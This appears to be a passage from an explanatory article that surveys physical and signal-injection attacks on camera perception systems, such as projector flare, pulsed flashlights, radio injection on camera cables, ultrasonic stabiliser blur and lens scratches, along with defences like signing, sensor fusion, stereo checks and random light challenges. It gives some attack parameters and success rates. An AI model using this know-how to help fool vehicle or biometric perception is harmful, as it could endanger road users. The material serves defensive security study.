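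An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, will build on the European text. ISO lists it as a working draft. iBeta expected it in 2027, while an expert at Ingenium, another testing company, thought it would take almost two more years to mature, according to Biometric Update.

Signing video inside the camera would be a better defence, and experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider it technically possible. They don't expect it to become compulsory soon, because many webcams and built-in cameras have no protection and regulators are not pressing for it. For now, a service that required signed video would turn away most of its customers.

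### What a valid tag or signature leaves open

Authentication starts when the camera computes the tag or signature, so it can't detect a sticker on the lens, or light or radio interference with the sensor. It also can't detect manipulation of the scene itself, so a picture of a stop sign with adversarial stickers on it still passes as authentic.

An attacker can also display an altered image on a screen and photograph it with a signing camera. Sony's cameras record depth information to show that the subject was three-dimensional rather than a flat screen. This blocks the simplest version of the attack, but a physical model or a staged scene has depth too. Sony warns that its report covers how someone made a picture, not whether the accompanying claim is true.

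After the check, the image's protection depends on the computer. An intruder who can write to the computer's memory can alter the frame after the processor has accepted it, and the tag also cannot reveal noise added later, inside the AI accelerator. Jang's design protects the image until the trusted environment hands over the signed file. A model running in the ordinary operating system would have to check the signature again immediately before using the image, and the resizing step between the check and the model would still need protection.

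In the billing fraud, the insurer can detect any later change to a photograph, however faint, if the retinal camera signs each one with a key that the clinic can't reach. A signature from the clinic itself would not help. Even with the camera's signature, the clinic could photograph another patient's diseased eye, unless the insurer can link the picture to the patient. The clinic also owns the camera and has plenty of time to look for a flaw in it, as Horshack did with the Z6III.

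Most images on the internet are unsigned, either because the camera didn't sign them or because a screenshot or upload removed the signature. A content filter therefore can't treat a missing signature as evidence of tampering without flagging nearly every image. It could skip some checks for signed photographs, but an attacker would send an altered picture without a signature.

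## Checking images against other sensors and the physics of the scene

Authentication can't help if the camera itself records a false picture. In *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020), the attacker causes this by shining a projector into the lens.

To detect such a picture, a system has to compare the frame with something else, such as another sensor's data, earlier frames or a signal the system sent out. These comparisons can also expose a frame an attacker altered on the cable.

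### Interference with light, radio waves and sound

The GhostImage attack uses lens flare. Some of the light from a bright source bounces between the glass elements of a lens and lands elsewhere on the sensor as a faint patch, called a ghost. Man and colleagues aimed a projector at the camera from the side, formed a pattern inside a ghost and lined the pattern up with a real road sign in the image. The projector doesn't have to stand in front of the sign, or even appear in the picture.

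The pattern gets coarser with distance. With an $80 zoom lens on the projector, it had 32 × 32 blocks at one metre but only 2 × 2 at five. Projecting a shrunken picture of another sign produced the intended wrong label about a third of the time at up to three metres, but never at five. Patterns computed from the classifier's weights succeeded much more often. Outdoors, with the camera on a car's bonnet and the projector four metres away on the kerb, they worked 51% of the time at dusk and 43% at night, but never at noon because the sunlight was too strong.

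*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on high dynamic range (HDR) mode, in which a camera takes several exposures of different lengths and merges them into one frame, on the assumption that the lighting stays constant. The researchers pointed a 2-watt flashlight at cameras from two metres away and pulsed it 120 times a second, so some exposures received more extra light than others. The attacker doesn't have to touch the camera or synchronise the pulses with it.

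On a Wyze home security camera, a third of the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light of the same measured brightness, and the typical frame was darker than with no flashlight. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro were also at least 80% darker than under steady light, but several other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures. In simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres and was slight in daylight.

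They also tested a driver-assistance device in a parked car, with the flashlight three metres ahead. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, and the device's screen showed neither a planned path nor a blocked one. Since the car was parked, the test doesn't show how it would have driven.

Radio waves can corrupt an image as it travels along the cable from the sensor to the processor. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, held a probe about 2 centimetres from this cable and transmitted at about 3 watts. The cable picked up the signal, which corrupted some of the bits. In many cameras, a checksum detects such errors and the receiver discards the affected row of pixels, but the following rows then move up to fill the gap. Neighbouring rows have different colour filters, so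 the processor assigns the wrong colours to the shifted rows, and coloured strips appear across the picture.

The attack was tested on detectors that had first been adapted to unattacked pictures of the same kind. It cut the detection score of YOLOv8, a fast detector, by more than half on both image sets. Co-DETR, which has a different design, lost less than two percentage points on either set.

Sound can disturb the motion sensors that a camera uses to steady its picture. If a sensor takes r readings a second, a tone of frequency f can register as movement at a frequency of

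| f − n·r |

where n is the whole number that makes the result smallest. A sensor with 8,000 readings a second would register an ultrasonic tone of 24,010 Hz as a wobble of 10 Hz. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that isn't happening and blurs the picture.

In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) designed a printed roadside patch that misleads a detector only when this blur is present. Other cars can pass it safely, so an inspection vehicle would probably not find it. The attacker can put the ultrasonic speakers on the target car, in a following car or at the roadside. In outdoor driving tests, the best success rates over 150 consecutive frames were 100% for hiding an object and 86.4% for making the detector report one that wasn't there. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and caution that acoustic attacks need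 a close, precisely aimed source, and that background noise or the way the sensor is mounted can defeat them.

### A scratch on the lens

The attacker doesn't have to be present during the attack. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied small scratches on a lens or its protective cover, which someone could make while a car is parked or being serviced. A scratch has little effect until a bright, compact light such as a headlight shines on it and scatters into a streak across the picture. If the light comes from the car ahead, the streak follows that car from frame to frame.

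Some models estimate distance from a single picture, using cues such as outlines and shading, and the streak disturbs these cues. Adding simulated streaks to recorded driving scenes made the models judge vehicles to be up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. At those extremes, a car originally placed at 50 metres would appear at 34 or 68. Experiments with scratched acrylic and glass covers also produced substantial errors. A mechanic who found the scratch would probably take it for ordinary wear, whereas a printed sticker on the lens would look suspicious.

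### Why these attacks are borderline cases

Flare, scratches and stabiliser blur make the sensor's readout wrong, as a sticker on the lens does, so they are not input-only attacks. The pulsed flashlight is harder to classify because each exposure correctly records the light that fell on the sensor, and the picture goes wrong when the camera merges the exposures as it normally does.

The radio attack counts as input-only because it changes the bits on the cable after digitisation. With a message authentication code, the attacker could still stop the system from receiving an image but couldn't make it accept a false one.

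### The erased pedestrian and the lidar echo

Suppose the crossing has a lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, next to its camera. A pedestrian stands 20 metres away, and a device on the camera cable replaces the pedestrian in the image with background from an earlier frame. The laser pulse still returns from the pedestrian after about 133 billionths of a second, because the device can alter only the camera's data.

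Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system then matches their results. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes the usual method, which projects the box around each lidar detection onto the camera picture and looks for a camera detection that overlaps it enough. In this example, no camera detection does, so the outcome depends on how the system treats an unmatched lidar detection.

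| Attack on the camera's data | Camera reports | Lidar reports | If both must agree | If either is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erase a real pedestrian | nobody | somebody | The system misses the pedestrian | The system detects the pedestrian |
| Add a fake pedestrian | somebody | nobody | The system ignores the fake | The system reacts to the fake |

Ordinary errors involve the same trade-off. Suppose each sensor misses 2% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. If both must report a pedestrian, the system misses 3.96% of pedestrians and raises false alarms in 0.01% of empty scenes. If one report is enough, it misses 0.04% but raises false alarms in 1.99%. At the crossing, a false alarm only delays the cars, so accepting either report is safer. On a motorway, braking hard for a fake pedestrian could cause a rear-end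 collision.

Many systems weigh the sensors' confidence instead. If pedestrian and no pedestrian are equally likely beforehand and the sensors' errors are independent, the system can multiply the odds from each sensor. A lidar reading that gives a 95% probability of a pedestrian means odds of 19 to 1 in favour. A camera reading of 5% means 19 to 1 against, and the two cancel out. But if the attacker lowers the camera's figure to 0.1%, the odds against are 999 to 1 and the combined probability of a pedestrian is only 1.9%. Limiting how far any one sensor can move the result would prevent this, but would lose some accuracy when all the sensors are working properly.

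An attacker limited to the camera's data can avoid a mismatch by changing only what the other sensors don't measure. Domeke and colleagues point out that lidar and radar may not recover lane markings, the wording of signs or the colour of a traffic light. A stored map could reveal that a stop sign has been changed to a speed limit sign in the image, but it can't be used to check whether a light is red. Errors in distance are much easier to detect. If a scratched lens makes a car at 50 metres seem to be at 34, the lidar still measures about 50.

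Even an attacker who can edit the lidar data has to keep it consistent with the geometry of the scene. A person blocks the laser, which leaves a gap in the measurements of the ground behind them. If the attacker deletes the points that represent the person, the gap remains, so the attacker also has to invent the missing ground measurements. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list several defences that check for such inconsistencies.

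### What happened when attackers targeted fusion

Researchers often propose sensor fusion as a defence against attacks on single sensors, but they have seldom tested it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been evaluated on a system with sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found seven that included attacks on fused systems. In 16 of the 48, the researchers proposed fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

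Cao and colleagues succeeded with a physical object that both camera and lidar failed to detect, and Zhu, Miao and colleagues later extended the idea to radar. Hallyburton and colleagues also succeeded by forging only lidar points, which they placed along the camera's line of sight to an object it could see. A single camera measures direction much better than distance, so its image looked consistent with the fake points.

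An attack by Cheng and colleagues in 2024 is closer to the case of a tampered cable because it manipulates only the camera's input. It targets models that combine camera and lidar data before they decide what is there, which is known as early fusion. Such a model has no separate lidar result to compare with the camera's. With x as the picture, z as the lidar data and y as the correct answer, the attacker can search for the perturbation δ that

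maximises L(x + δ, z, y)

while z stays fixed. This is the usual gradient attack on a model with one extra input. If the model relies heavily on the picture, correct lidar data may not save it.

Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack on both sensors. They pasted a pedestrian into a road scene and added matching lidar points at the same place. The detector gave this phantom a score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. This is weak evidence against fusion, because the detector was based on PointPillars, which originally used only lidar. Khan and colleagues report no test with either fake alone, so the lidar points may have been enough to fool the detector.

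The sensor a system relies on most can also change from moment to moment. Shen and colleagues made a car drift off the road by feeding it false satellite positions and exploiting moments when its other location sensors were less certain. Someone with a device on a camera cable could similarly wait for fog or heavy rain, which weaken lidar.

Nobody has yet shown how sensor fusion affects the pulsed-light attack. Domeke and colleagues note that radar and lidar would keep working, but that a system may still rely on the camera if its frames have a valid format and trigger no fault warning.

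### When two cameras fail together

A second camera with an overlapping view is cheaper than a lidar and can also read signs. An attacker who has tapped only one cable can't remove the pedestrian from the other camera's picture. To fake a pedestrian in both pictures, the attacker has to place the figure correctly in each. If the cameras are B metres apart and have a focal length of F pixels, an object at distance Z appears in positions that differ by

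d = F · B / Z

If a stereo camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and its two lenses are 0.3 metres apart, the position of a pedestrian 20 metres away differs by 15 pixels between the two images. An attacker who got this difference wrong by one pixel would put a fake pedestrian more than a metre from the intended distance.

How much a second camera protects a system depends on how the system uses the two pictures. If it runs a detector on each picture, it can compare the results. A stereo system uses both pictures to calculate one distance, so an attacker needs to alter only one of them. For example, shifting a car by 5 pixels in one picture can increase the difference in its position between the pictures from 15 pixels to 20, which reduces the calculated distance from 20 metres to 15.

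Stereo can fail even if nobody tampers with the data. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how repeated patterns such as stripes interfere with matching between the two images. If the stripes are 10 pixels apart, a true difference of 15 pixels between an object's positions in the two images can look much the same as one of 5 or 25, which would put the object at 60 or 12 metres instead of 20. A team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system estimated that part of the vehicle was close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

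The team found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and an ordinary fence can trigger it too. A second stereo system from another manufacturer may therefore not help. The team developed software that recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing the wrong match, and they modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns. A lidar would be a separate check because it doesn't match pictures.

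Cameras that share a computer can also fail together. If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking into each of two independent camera systems, the chance of breaking into both is 1 in 10,000. If both cameras send their frames to one computer, an intruder on that computer can alter both, so the chance of compromising both is 1 in 100. A lidar connected to the same computer has the same problem. Separate computers running identical software only partly solve it, because one flaw may let the attacker into both.

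### Consistency over time

Real objects move smoothly, so a system can predict where a pedestrian will be in the next frame. Tracking software usually keeps an object for a short time after the detector loses it. An attack that works in only some frames may therefore have no effect, or may raise an alarm by making objects flicker. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which keeping a car's prediction of another vehicle's path wrong over six frames was much harder than making it wrong in one.

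Tracking can also prolong an attack. Jia and colleagues moved a detected object's box in a few frames, and the tracker then continued along the wrong path. To hide a pedestrian reliably from a check that compares frames over time, an attacker has to erase the pedestrian from the moment they enter the picture, so that the system has no earlier detection to compare with.

In a moving car, the system can also compare the motion in the picture with the wheel speed and steering. This comparison would expose recorded footage, but probably not a device that alters only part of the live picture.

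A similar check compares the exposures within a single HDR frame. Domeke and colleagues wrote a filter that discards an exposure if its brightness is inconsistent with earlier or undisturbed ones. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The typical brightness error fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. The researchers corrupted only the longest of three exposures, so an attack on two at once might get past the filter. The unoptimised prototype also took 109 milliseconds per frame, more than three times the 33 available at 30 frames a second.

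### Sending out a random signal

A challenge-and-response defence sends out a signal that the attacker can't predict and checks that it comes back. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable form, and some radar designs vary their frequencies at random. The system can then detect a fake echo that doesn't match the latest signal, although Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite attacks that still work against some of the newer lidars.

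A camera normally sends out nothing, but an infrared lamp could provide the challenge. The system could switch the lamp at the crossing on or off at random for each frame and check that the brightness of the picture follows. Yesterday's recording would have about a one in a billion chance of matching the pattern for 30 frames. This would catch someone who unplugs the camera and plays a recording, at least at night, when the lamp is bright enough to visibly change the picture.

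The flicker challenge would do little against a device that receives the live picture, because it shows only that someone had access to a current picture, not that the picture is unaltered. The device could erase the pedestrian and leave the flicker in the rest of the frame. It could even measure the flicker and add it to the recording.

A lamp that projects a new random pattern of dots in every frame would make forgery harder. Where each dot appears in the image depends on the distance of the surface it hits, so the dots on the pedestrian would appear in different places than if they had hit the background. To erase the pedestrian, the device would need a three-dimensional model of the crossing and would have to calculate where those dots would have landed on the pavement behind before the next frame arrived.

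Domeke and colleagues suggest using randomness more simply, by slightly shifting the timing of the camera's exposures so that a pulsed light can't keep hitting the same ones. They haven't tested this, and it would need changes to the camera's software and could disrupt systems that expect frames at regular intervals. It also wouldn't stop a device on the cable, which receives each frame only after the exposures have ended.
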